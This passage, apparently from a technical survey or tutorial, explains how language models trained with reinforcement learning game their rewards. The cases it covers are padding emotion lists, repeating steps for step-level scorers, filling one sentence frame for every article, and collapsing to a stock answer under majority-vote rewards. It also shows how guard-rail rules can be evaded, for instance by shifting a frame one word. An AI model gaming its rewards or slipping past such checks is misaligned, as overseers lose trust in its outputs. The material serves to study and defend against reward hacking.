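A score can encourage redundancy even if it doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the score is the fraction of $r$ target items that a text contains. Adding a word with probability $p > 0$ of matching a new item raises the expected score by $p/r$, however small $p$ is. ROUGE's F1 score is stricter, because an extra word raises the expected score only when $p > F/2$, where $F$ is the score before the word is added.

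The Summary Loop's coverage score is close to a plain hit count. It counts the blanks that BERT restores and subtracts nothing for words that don't help. Repeating a word exactly probably adds little, because the first mention already helped BERT restore the blanks it could. A synonym or a rewording is more likely to help BERT restore another blank, so a hit-counting score mostly encourages saying the same thing in different words.

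Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, ran into this problem with a model that watches a video clip and lists the emotions of the person in it. The model can use any words, and the reward compares its list with labels chosen by people. To avoid penalising the model for using different words from the human labellers, the scoring program first reduces words such as "happier" to "happy" and merges synonyms such as "joyful" with "happy". It then groups the remaining words with an *emotion wheel*, a chart that arranges specific emotions under broader ones, removes duplicates, and computes an F1 score on the groups. The program averages the results from five different wheels.

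Suppose the human labels for a clip are "happy" and "surprised", and that they fall into different groups.

- The list "happy" matches one of the two groups and contains nothing wrong, for a score of 0.67.
- The list "happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" also scores 0.67 if the program puts all four words in one group.
- The list "happy, angry" scores 0.5, because "angry" is wrong.

Adding a wrong emotion therefore lowers the score, while adding a synonym does not. An extra word might also match a label that the others missed, perhaps because one of the wheels groups it differently. Since near-synonyms could raise the score with little risk of lowering it, the model learned to write long lists of overlapping words.

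Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than the human labels contain. With $o$ words in the model's list and $y$ labels, the factors are

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{o-y+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{y}{o}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log y}{\log o}$$

For six words and three labels, the three penalties come to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists. The model's test score was 68.39 out of 100 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, so the padding had added less than one point.

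Lian and colleagues recommend $P_2$ or $P_3$ because $P_1$ was so strict that it degraded the reward during training. But $P_3$ isn't always the mildest. If a clip has only one label, $\log y$ is zero, and a model that lists a second word gets no reward, even if the first was right.

### Scoring models that overlook repetition

Unlike a human reader, a scoring model may not mark down a text that states the same step of an argument ten times, particularly if the model rates the text in small pieces.

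In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two standard scorers of this type, which had learned from solutions with labelled steps. The reward for each solution was the sum of its step scores, and they did not check the final answers. In both runs, the reward rose sharply while accuracy on test problems fell. The solutions became very long, and a measure of repeated word sequences, which runs from 0 to 1, was close to 1.

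Zhang and colleagues attribute this to scorers that judge steps too much in isolation and tie them too loosely to the final result. Such a scorer still rates a correct step as correct when the solution repeats it. Adding up the step scores probably made the problem worse. If every step gets 0.9, a solution with five steps scores 4.5, and repeating the last step ten more times raises the total to 13.5.

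Their own scorer estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was right until then. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

This term is never above zero, so an extra step can't increase the total. With $h(t) = 0.1$ at every step, a five-step solution gets −0.53 and a fifteen-step one gets −1.58. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole chain of reasoning is correct. Like the sum of log-probabilities above, it could in principle favour solutions that are too short, but the bias should be weaker here because a step that is certain to be right doesn't lower the total.

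The generator trained with this reward did not become repetitive. It solved 77.8 percent of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.6 and 72.0 percent for the generators trained on the other two scorers.

Judges that assess a whole text can miss repetition too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. In the standard version of the method, a judge model scores each story from 0 to 1 using a *rubric*, a fixed checklist of qualities such as a clear plot. The score rose almost to its maximum during training. But when a stronger model compared the stories with those written by the model before this training, it found no consistent improvement as training went on.

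The stories also became more repetitive, with the same word sequences recurring more often, and some contained stray non-English words. A story can have a clear plot and still reuse its phrases, so scoring stories on a checklist of such qualities may do little to discourage repetition. The model's choices also became more predictable, and its entropy fell to 73 percent of the starting value.

Motwani and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs on one quality at a time, and the researchers added a new quality every 100 steps. They chose that interval because, in models trained on a single quality, the stories' overall standard peaked at around 100 steps and then declined even as the chosen quality kept improving. With both changes, entropy stayed at 93 percent of its starting value. Adding qualities gradually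 seems to matter, because entropy fell to 83 percent within 300 steps without it. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons.

### When repetition pays under a word limit

The Summary Loop has two defences against repetition that a plain probability reward lacks. It gives coverage five times the weight of fluency, and it limits the length of the summary. Under the limit, a repeated phrase takes up space that new information could have filled. Swapping content for repetition raises the total only if

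$$\text{fluency gained} > 5 \times \text{coverage lost}$$

The fluency side of this can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an average loss of 2 earns a fluency score of 1 and a loss of 6 earns 0. A summary of 20 tokens with an average loss of 4 then has a fluency of 0.5. If the summarizer replaces the last ten tokens with a copy of the first ten, and the copied tokens have a loss of only 0.2, the average becomes

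$$\frac{10 \times 4 + 10 \times 0.2}{20} = 2.1$$

and fluency rises to 0.975. The gain of 0.475 outweighs any loss of coverage below 0.095. With 15 blanks, each worth 0.067, the copy pays if the ten discarded tokens had restored only one blank. If they had restored two, it doesn't.

In the figures that Laban and colleagues published, going from the first 10 words of an article to the first 24 raised coverage by 0.109, or roughly 0.08 for every ten words. That is slightly less than 0.095, so if a token is about a word, copying would score slightly higher than adding ten more words of the article's opening. Because the loss values are invented, the example can't show how often this would happen with real summaries, but it shows that a weight of five doesn't rule repetition out.

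The incentive to repeat is strongest near the end of a summary, where the remaining words may restore few blanks or none. If the summary already includes everything useful before it reaches the length limit, repetition loses no coverage, so any gain in fluency raises the total score. Laban and colleagues did not rely on the weights to prevent this, and one of their guard rails penalises repetition directly.

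## Why does one sentence frame for every input score well?

A model can also repeat a sentence frame across outputs, as with the Summary Loop's "X talks with Y about the Z". A rule against repeated phrases doesn't catch this, because no phrase recurs within any one summary. The frame scores well because it gets a moderate reward on almost any article, whereas a summary written for one article may get a little more or a lot less.

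### How a frame produces false statements

Suppose an article reports that a judge sent a driver to prison after a fatal crash. A summarizer that relies on the frame writes "The judge talks with the driver about the crash". The coverage model, BERT, can then use the words "judge", "driver" and "crash" to fill in blanks in the masked article. "The judge jailed the driver over the crash" would be true, but would score higher for coverage only if "jailed" helped BERT fill in another blank.

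The model uses the same verb whatever the article reports, so it often misstates events to fit the names into the pattern, as Laban and colleagues observed. A vague verb probably helps with fluency too. Politicians, companies and athletes all talk with one another in the news, so "talks with" is likely next to almost any pair of names, while "jailed" is unlikely next to most.

### A safe score against a gamble

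The following example shows how a frame can outscore better summaries. The numbers are illustrative, except for the successful summary's coverage and fluency, which are the averages for human headlines.

| Summary | Coverage | Fluency | Total (5 × coverage + fluency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Tailored summary that succeeds | 0.144 | 0.479 | 1.20 |
| Tailored summary that fails | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

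If the model's tailored summaries succeed half the time, they average

$$0.5 \times 1.20 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.875$$

which is well below the frame's 1.15. With a success rate of $p$, tailored summaries do better on average only if

$$1.20\,p + 0.55\,(1-p) > 1.15, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 0.92$$

A model that is still learning to summarize will rarely be that reliable.

The training updates depend on the same score differences. Once the greedy summary, which serves as the baseline, is the frame, a successful tailored summary beats it by 0.05 and gets a weak push upwards, while a failed one falls short by 0.60 and gets a push downwards twelve times as strong. The model could still learn to write only the tailored summaries that succeed if it could tell in advance which ones would. But it would have to learn that skill from many different articles, each needing different words, while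 every article on which the frame wins makes the same few words more likely.

Giving coverage more weight would not easily solve the problem. With these numbers and even odds, tailored summaries outscore the frame only when coverage has more than 21 times the weight of fluency. At that weight, the score would barely reward the summarizer for writing proper sentences.

A model can also get stuck on a frame. When the sampled summary and the greedy summary are the same filled-in frame, the difference between their rewards is zero, so the update does nothing. Training moves the model away from the frame only when it samples something else that scores higher.

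### Why the reward cannot register a shared pattern

The Summary Loop scores each summary separately, and training only averages these scores over the articles. A hundred summaries that score 1.15 each have an average of 1.15, whether they use a hundred sentence patterns or one.

Scoring each summary more carefully can reduce the frame's reward. For instance, an added fact-checking score would catch many of its false statements. But scoring summaries one at a time can't penalise the model for using the same frame across summaries. That requires information about other outputs, which the Summary Loop's rule against frame-filling takes from a record of recent summaries.

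### Two kinds of variety

To detect shared patterns during training, a developer has to distinguish two ways in which outputs can vary. A model may write different things when it gets the same input several times, and it may write different things for different inputs. Information theory separates them with an identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the output. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how varied the outputs are when pooled over all inputs, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures the variety that remains once the input is known. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much you can learn about the input from the output. In words, the total variety equals the part that the input explains plus the part that it doesn't.

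Suppose there are four equally likely articles, and measure entropy in bits, so that $n$ equally likely sentences have an entropy of $\log_2 n$.

| What the model writes | $H(Z)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sentences, different for each article | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Either of two sentences, the same two for every article | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of eight sentences, the same eight for every article | 3 | 0 | 3 |
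| One sentence, different for each article | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One sentence, the same for every article | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers often track entropy during training to check that a model's outputs haven't become too uniform. This entropy usually corresponds to $H(Z \mid X)$, which is 1 bit in both of the first two rows, even though the model in the second row doesn't use the article at all. The model in the third row doesn't use it either, and has the highest $H(Z \mid X)$ in the table.

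### Template collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call the pattern in the second and third rows *template collapse*, where outputs vary for a single input but hardly depend on which input the model received. They studied language-model agents, which repeatedly observe a situation, write reasoning, and choose an action. In most experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on tasks that included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the slippery grid FrozenLake, and mathematics problems. The rewards came from the tasks, such as 10 points for finishing a Sokoban puzzle, so template collapse can occur without a self-scored objective.

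Computing the mutual information of long texts exactly isn't practical, so they used a retrieval test. It takes a batch of inputs and the reasoning the model wrote for them. For each piece of reasoning $Z_i$, the program computes how probable the model would find that text if it had received each of the inputs $X_j$ in turn:

$$L_{i,j} = \log p_\theta(Z_i \mid X_j)$$

The test counts a hit when the true input gives the highest value. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignored the input would score a hit by chance 1/64 of the time, or about 1.6 percent. A second version measures how much more probable the text is under its own input than under the average of all the inputs. Both versions reuse the outputs from training and need no additional model.

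When agents were trained without a countermeasure, the retrieval score fell before their success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format didn't reveal the problem either, since some runs followed the required format almost perfectly and still had low input dependence. The reasoning also grew shorter during training in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues checked its length.

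They then compared many runs to see which measures correlated with success at the task. The best measure of input dependence had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is moderate, and part of it may come from runs with a countermeasure that tended to raise both input dependence and success. The result still counts against relying on entropy alone, because higher entropy went with slightly worse performance.

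High input dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. In one comparison on Sokoban, a method that selected training examples by length raised retrieval accuracy from 54 to 91 percent, but the agent's best success rate fell from 17 to 16 percent. Another selection method raised the success rate to 45 percent while retrieval accuracy fell to 36 percent.

### Frame-filling passes the retrieval test

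Frame-filling differs from template collapse because the slots still depend on the input. "The judge talks with the driver about the crash" contains three words from its article, so a retrieval test would easily match the sentence to the article. In the table of four articles, a summarizer that fills in the same frame for every article belongs in the fourth row, where the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four inputs.

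The retrieval test therefore measures whether an output identifies its input, which a list of names can do, and not whether it describes what happened. A version that hid the names and key terms before matching would probably detect the frame, because the remaining words, "talks with" and "about the", are the same for every article. A model can also mix the two failures. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share $\alpha$ of the outputs comes from a template that ignores the input, and the rest are as before, the mutual information falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its earlier value. A model that starts at 2 bits and uses such a template for half its outputs keeps at most 1 bit.

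### When rewards barely vary

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to inputs on which all of the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail with the same score, none beats the baseline, here their average, and the puzzle contributes nothing to learning the task. They show that the size of the task-related update for an input $x$ has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

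where $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)$ is the variance of the reward over attempts at that input, and $C$ depends on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the model's parameters. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0. The variance is then 0.25 for a puzzle that the agent solves half the time, and about 0.01 for one that it solves 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. For the same $C$, the limit is five times higher for the first puzzle.

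Training often includes two further terms that don't depend on the reward. A KL penalty discourages the model's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, and an entropy bonus encourages the model to keep its choices varied. When Wang and colleagues sorted inputs into six groups by reward variance, the task-related updates grew with the variance, while the updates from the KL and entropy terms were about the same size in every group. These terms therefore make up most of the update on low-variance inputs. According to *RAGEN-2*, they act on reasoning in the same way for every input and gradually erase the differences in reasoning between inputs. The entropy bonus still keeps the outputs varied, so an entropy monitor shows nothing unusual.

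An experiment on Sokoban supports the reward-variance part of this account. The inputs were ranked by reward variance, and each of four runs trained on only a quarter of the ranking.

| Inputs used | Success rate | Input-dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The evidence against the KL and entropy terms is weaker. A KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning depends on the input, so a strong penalty should help preserve that dependence. One of the paper's theoretical results also suggests this. In its additional plots, runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a countermeasure kept their input dependence stable, while the run without a countermeasure lost it. Low reward variance may do harm mainly by letting random noise dominate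 the updates.

### Training only on informative inputs

The proposed remedy is to skip inputs with little reward variance. At each step the program ranks the inputs by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total. If eight inputs have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the total is 10, and the program keeps the first three. As training progresses, more inputs yield identical rewards, so the program discards more of them.

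The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's highest success rate in each task with each of two common training algorithms. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | PPO | PPO with filtering | GRPO | GRPO with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Mathematics problems | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
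| Countdown | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

Filtering raised the average over the tasks for every algorithm and model tested, though some results got worse, including GRPO on FrozenLake. In a test on Sokoban, it also made each training step 26 to 41 percent faster because fewer inputs entered the update. Peak success rates don't show whether a model collapsed later. In another Sokoban comparison that tracked this, the unfiltered run's success rate fell below 1 percent at some point, while the run with the 90 percent rule never fell that low.

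The method needs inputs that differ in how informative they are. In the FrozenLake runs with GRPO, all the inputs had similar reward variances, so the filter discarded useful data more or less at random. The method also needs variance that reflects the quality of the attempts. When Wang and colleagues made the ice more slippery, so that chance decided more of the outcomes, filtering kept its advantage up to 50 percent randomness and lost it at 80 percent and above. They also warn that a capable model could learn to inflate the variance of its rewards to get past the filter.

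A separate test suggests that performance can improve without restoring input dependence. A variant kept all the inputs but used only the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each one. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. With the standard filter, success rose to 23.6 percent and the input-dependence score to 1.80.

### One answer for every question

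A model can earn a self-consistency reward most reliably by ignoring the input. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on problems without reference answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution scored 1 if it ended in the most common final answer and 0 otherwise.

The average reward for a problem is therefore the share of solutions that agree with the majority. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average is 0.625, whether or not they are right. A model that answers "1" to everything gets the full reward on every problem. If the reward were based on true answers, the model would earn it only on problems whose answer is 1.

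Agreement works as a reward at first because a capable model's majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. On two of the three training sets, accuracy on new problems rose about as much as it did when the model was trained on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate early on, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell, while the accuracy of the model trained on true answers kept rising. At its peak, the self-trained model reached about 75 percent of the other model's final performance.

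At the same time as the fall, the reward rose suddenly and the model's probabilities moved sharply away from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage", a dash and the final answer 1. It gave the same final answer to the other problems, each time with different unrelated tokens. These responses fit the pattern of template collapse, since the tokens vary almost at random but have hardly any relation to the question.

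A model's answers can also come to agree completely without a stock answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 competition problems, it settled on one response per problem for nearly all of them, yet its accuracy on them stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agree, after which the reward no longer varies and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still differ, and a stock answer raises agreement on all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a similar mathematical account, in which a change that shifts all answers the same way earns reward on every problem at once.

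Three remedies worked within the length of the experiments.

- Stopping early. The peak came at nearly the same step on different test sets, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1 percent of DAPO, was enough to find it.
- Fixing the labels. The original model's majority answers served as labels throughout, so the model could no longer change the label by changing its own answers. Training was stable and reached a similar accuracy.
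- Using easier problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO showed no collapse after three passes through the data.

On the easy problems, the reward quickly approached its maximum and then levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from. A lack of variation in the reward caused the trouble in *RAGEN-2*, but here it may have protected the model, because the reward itself pushed towards a stock answer. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

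### Correct working, wrong answer

A model can reason correctly, give a wrong final answer, and still earn the agreement reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained by majority vote on science questions. In one, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution and correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams. In the other, it was asked for the top speed of a wheel and derived the correct formula. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and received the full reward, because all its other attempts had also ended in 0.

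The same thing happened in experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*. A problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of

$$3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \cfrac{1}{3}}} = \frac{109}{33}$$

The model trained by majority vote found the fraction, added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then stated that the answer was 0. A retrieval test on the whole response would probably not detect a problem, because the working is specific to this question. But the final answer, which is the only part that affects the reward, no longer depends on the input.

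Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem a "self-consistent illusion". The model supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them, so growing agreement looks like progress even when the answers are wrong. In their majority-vote runs, the accuracy of the majority answers improved briefly and then fell almost to zero.

They tried two ways of taking the standard from elsewhere. In one, a second model rephrased each question, and the majority answer to each version served as the label for the other. Training was stable on one set of problems but still collapsed on a version of DAPO. They suspect that the DAPO questions allowed less varied rephrasing. A more basic weakness is that a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both versions, so rephrasing makes a stock answer harder to arrive at but doesn't lower its reward.

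In the other method, the labels came from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the teacher's parameters became a weighted average of their old values and those of the model in training, with the weight on the old values rising from 99 percent to 99.99 percent by the end. This version remained stable on both sets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on a test of school-level word problems and a harder test of competition problems, after training on the DAPO problems.

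| Source of the labels | Word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Majority on rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| Slowly changing teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% |

Training on the teacher's labels even beat training on true answers for the word problems, though not for the harder test. A teacher that never changed did worse because its labels couldn't improve as the model did. But a teacher that is updated to match the model can also pick up a stock answer from it, so slow updates may delay that outcome without ruling it out.

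## How do the training guard rails work?

Laban and colleagues wrote three guard rails for the Summary Loop, against repetition, unfinished sentences and frame-filling. Each is a yes-or-no test that a program runs on a finished summary during training. Every failed test takes 2 points off the total:

$$R'(D,S) = 5 \times \text{Coverage}(D,S) + \text{Fluency}(S) - 2\,(g_{\text{rep}} + g_{\text{end}} + g_{\text{frame}})$$

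Each $g$ is 1 if the summary breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't.

Two points is a large penalty. The average human headline scores about 1.2, so breaking one rule would lower its score to −0.8. To make up the loss through coverage alone, a summary would need to raise its coverage score by 0.4, which is slightly more than the average coverage score of human-written CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

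### The three rules

The repetition rule forbids a summary from using any three-word sequence more than once. A program can check this by moving a three-word window along the text and storing each sequence it finds. "The council closed the bridge, the council closed the bridge" fails at the eighth word, where "the council closed" recurs. Laban and colleagues chose three words because such sequences rarely recur in common summarization datasets. The rule also penalizes some harmless repetition, so a summary that mentions the Bank of England twice loses as many points as one that repeats the same phrase over and over.

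The rule against unfinished sentences checks only whether the model produced its end marker before reaching the length limit, where summaries often broke off.

The frame-filling rule needs a record of earlier output.

1. The program keeps the last 100 summaries that the model wrote.
2. For each position (first word, second word and so on), it counts how often each word occurs there.
3. If any word fills the same position in more than half of the summaries, the program applies the penalty.

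With "X talks with Y about the Z", the rule caught "talks" in second position and "about" in fifth.

Laban and colleagues don't specify which summaries lose points in the third step. The penalty could apply to every summary written while the pattern lasts, or only to those with the frequent word in that position. The second reading is more plausible, because training compares two summaries of the same article, and a penalty on both would cancel out. It also fits their report that 2.5 percent of the final models' summaries broke this rule, since that figure counts violations by individual summary. The notes they published with their code also support this reading, because they describe a guard-rail function that takes one document and one summary and returns a score.

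### How a penalty changes the training step

The Summary Loop uses Rennie and colleagues' self-critical training, in which the greedy summary of an article serves as the baseline for a sampled one. With the penalties included, the difference that drives the update is

$$(R^s - \hat{R}) - 2\,(g^s - \hat{g})$$

where $R^s$ and $\hat{R}$ are the scores of the sampled and greedy summaries before penalties, and $g^s$ and $\hat{g}$ are the numbers of rules they break. Suppose that the sampled summary earns 1.3 before penalties and the greedy one 1.1.

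| Which summary breaks a rule | Sampled score | Greedy score | Push on the sampled summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| Only the sampled one | −0.7 | 1.1 | −1.8 |
| Only the greedy one | 1.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Both | −0.7 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

If only the sampled summary breaks a rule, training strongly discourages it, even though it scored better on coverage and fluency.

If only the greedy summary breaks a rule, the update strongly raises the probability of the sampled one, and the greedy summary becomes less likely only as a result. Almost any sampled summary would benefit in this way. Even a garbled one that scores 0.3 would beat the penalised greedy summary by 1.2. So the penalty moves the model away from a fault without ensuring that it writes well.

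When both summaries break a rule, the penalty cancels out, so the guard rail has no effect. In this example, training reinforces the sampled summary even though it breaks a rule.

### Why penalties work best before a habit forms

The cancellation makes an established habit hard to remove. To see how hard, let $q$ be the share of sampled summaries that break a rule, and simplify the model to a single adjustable number $z$ that controls this share through $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The penalty costs the model $2q$ points on average, so training pushes $z$ down with a force of

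$$\frac{d(2q)}{dz} = 2q(1-q)$$

The greedy summary's score doesn't appear in this formula, because a baseline has no effect on the average update.

| Share of summaries that break the rule | Average force against the habit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

The penalty's effect on training is as weak when 99 percent of sampled summaries break the rule as when 1 percent do, but at 1 percent there is little to correct. At 99 percent, the greedy summary almost certainly breaks the rule too, so the penalty cancels in 99 out of 100 updates and affects training only when a sampled summary follows the rule. If the model never produces such a sample, the penalty has no effect.

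The rules against repetition and unfinished sentences apply from the first summary, so they can act while a fault is still rare. The frame-filling rule can't act until the same word fills the same position in more than half of recent summaries. A penalty is nearly at its strongest at that point, but the rule switches off once the share falls back to half. If the frame still scores better than the alternatives, nothing prevents its share from rising back to half.

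### What the rules miss

The repetition rule compares exact words, so a summary can repeat its content in slightly different words without penalty. One of the Summary Loop's test summaries, about a singer's daughter in hospital, reported that "Bobbi was awake", that "her daughter was awake" and that "She was going to be awake". If punctuation doesn't count, no three-word sequence occurs twice in that summary.

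The end-marker rule allows a fragment as long as the marker follows it. For example, a summary about a villa on Lake Garda ended with "For about 18 million Euros." The rule also wrongly penalises a summary whose last sentence ends exactly at the length limit.

The frame-filling rule can miss more repetition. A model could write 48 of its last 100 summaries as "X talks with Y about the Z" and another 48 as "X meets Y over the Z". Two frames would then account for 96 of the 100 summaries, but no word would fill any position more than 48 times unless the other four summaries added to the counts.

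Shifting a frame by one word also evades the rule. If 50 of 100 summaries read "X talks with Y about the Z" and the other 50 read "Today X talks with Y about the Z", then "talks" is the second word in 50 and the third word in 50, and the rule requires more than 50 in one position. Names of different lengths can cause the same shift by accident, since "talks" is the second word in "Merkel talks with" and the third in "Angela Merkel talks with". If 45 summaries began with a one-word name, 40 with a two-word name and 15 with a longer one, all 100 could use the frame without triggering the rule.

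Ordinary writing can also trigger the penalty. If 60 of the last 100 summaries began with "The", each of those 60 would lose 2 points, however different they were otherwise. A lower threshold would catch more frames but also cause more false alarms like this. Counting word sequences wherever they occur would catch shifted frames, but also stock phrases such as "according to the".

### Multiplying the scores in *Keep it Simple*

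In *Keep it Simple*, their 2021 system for rewriting news paragraphs in plainer English, Laban and colleagues changed how guard rails enter the reward. Each component lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$R = \text{Simplicity} \times \text{Fluency} \times \text{Salience} \times \text{Guard rails}$$

Salience measures how much of the original paragraph's content the output keeps. The guard-rail factor is 1 if the output passes every rule and 0 otherwise, so breaking one rule removes the whole reward.

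Multiplying the scores also makes it harder for good scores to make up for a bad one. If simplicity, fluency and salience are all 0.8, their product is 0.51. If fluency drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.06, while the average would fall only from 0.8 to 0.57.

When two outputs both break a rule in the Summary Loop, the one with better coverage and fluency can still gain probability. In *Keep it Simple* both score zero, so neither can gain from the comparison. The disadvantage is that a nearly acceptable output gets the same score as a very bad one.

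### Scores with a target

Several components of *Keep it Simple* also limit how much the model can gain by pushing one quality to an extreme. The simplicity score multiplies a score for sentence structure by a score for word choice, and each of these two scores has a target.

For sentence structure the program uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text from the length of its sentences and words. Laban and colleagues first aimed for a drop of four grades in every paragraph. They changed this after studying 40,000 pairs of paragraphs from Newsela, a project in which educators rewrite news articles for different school grades. The educators simplified difficult paragraphs more than easy ones, so the target became

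$$t = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } F < 4 \\ 0.5F - 1.9 & \text{if } 4 \le F < 12 \\ 0.8F - 5.6 & \text{if } F \ge 12 \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the original paragraph's grade level. A paragraph at grade 11 should drop by 3.6 grades. According to their description, the score depends on how close the actual drop $d$ comes to the target, which suggests

$$\text{Structure score} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|d - t|}{t}\right)$$

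The code printed in the paper subtracts the grade levels in the opposite order and omits the absolute value, so it would give full marks to a paragraph that the model had not changed. This is probably a misprint.

The word-choice score compares how common the inserted and deleted words are, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8. The target is an average increase of 0.4, the median in the Newsela pairs. Replacing "vigorous" (3.54) with "strong" (5.23) is an increase of 1.69. Taken literally, the formula gives a score of zero to any increase of 0.8 or more, so a paragraph with only this change would get no reward.

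The language-model part of the fluency score has a ceiling instead. It compares the average log-probability of the new paragraph with that of the original. The new paragraph gets full marks if its average is at least as high as the original's, zero if it is lower by 1.3 or more, and a linearly scaled score in between. The ceiling removes the incentive to repeat phrases once the new paragraph is as probable as the original, though repetition could still help a less probable paragraph reach that level.

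Laban and colleagues used human-written simplifications to choose these targets, but the model doesn't need a human version of each paragraph it trains on.

### A fluency judge that keeps learning

The other part of the fluency score comes from a model that Laban and colleagues trained alongside the generator. This model starts from RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, and estimates the probability that a paragraph is an original news paragraph. Once the program has collected 2,000 original and generated paragraphs, it trains the model on 90 percent of them for five passes. It then tests the five resulting versions on the remaining 10 percent and keeps the best.

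This judge can respond to patterns across outputs, which a frozen model can't. If the generator starts using one sentence frame everywhere, that frame becomes a reliable sign of generated text, and the next round of training should teach the judge to mark it down. The judge can detect the frame even when its position varies, unlike a count of words by position. But its examples of authentic text are the original, more complicated paragraphs, so it may also learn to treat simple writing as a sign of generated text.

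To measure salience, *Keep it Simple* reuses the idea of the coverage score but blanks out about 40 percent of the text, which is every word except very common ones such as "the". A simplified paragraph should keep nearly all the content, not just the main points as a summary does. The human simplifications in the Newsela pairs scored 0.76 on average.

### Length limits and a ban on new names

*Keep it Simple* has two guard rails. The first requires the output to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original. Laban and colleagues chose these limits because 98 percent of the human simplifications in the Newsela pairs fall within them.

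The second guard rail is a crude check on accuracy. A separate program finds the named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in both paragraphs. The reward becomes zero if the output contains an entity that the original doesn't. Laban and colleagues found that the new names a model introduces are usually mistakes, although a writer might reasonably replace "La Paz" with "Bolivia".

A model can still make false statements about the names it was given. If the original reports that Merkel criticised Macron, "Macron criticised Merkel" passes. The rule also doesn't prevent wrong verbs, which were the main problem with "talks with".

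Neither guard rail checks directly for repetition or frames. A model could repeat a sentence within the length limit without triggering either, so *Keep it Simple* relies on its other scores, especially the retrained judge, to discourage such text.

### Eight samples in place of two

Laban and colleagues also changed the baseline. In ordinary self-critical training, the sampled and greedy outputs sometimes earn almost the same reward, so the update is close to zero. In their experiments, this could happen with 30 percent of samples. Their alternative, *k-SCST*, draws $k$ samples for each paragraph and compares each one with the average:

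$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\bar{R} - R_j)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward of sample $y_j$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all $k$ samples. Minimising the loss $L$ makes above-average samples more likely and below-average ones less likely.

With eight samples, a guard rail can act in more cases. Suppose every clean sample earns 0.4 and every sample that breaks a rule earns 0.

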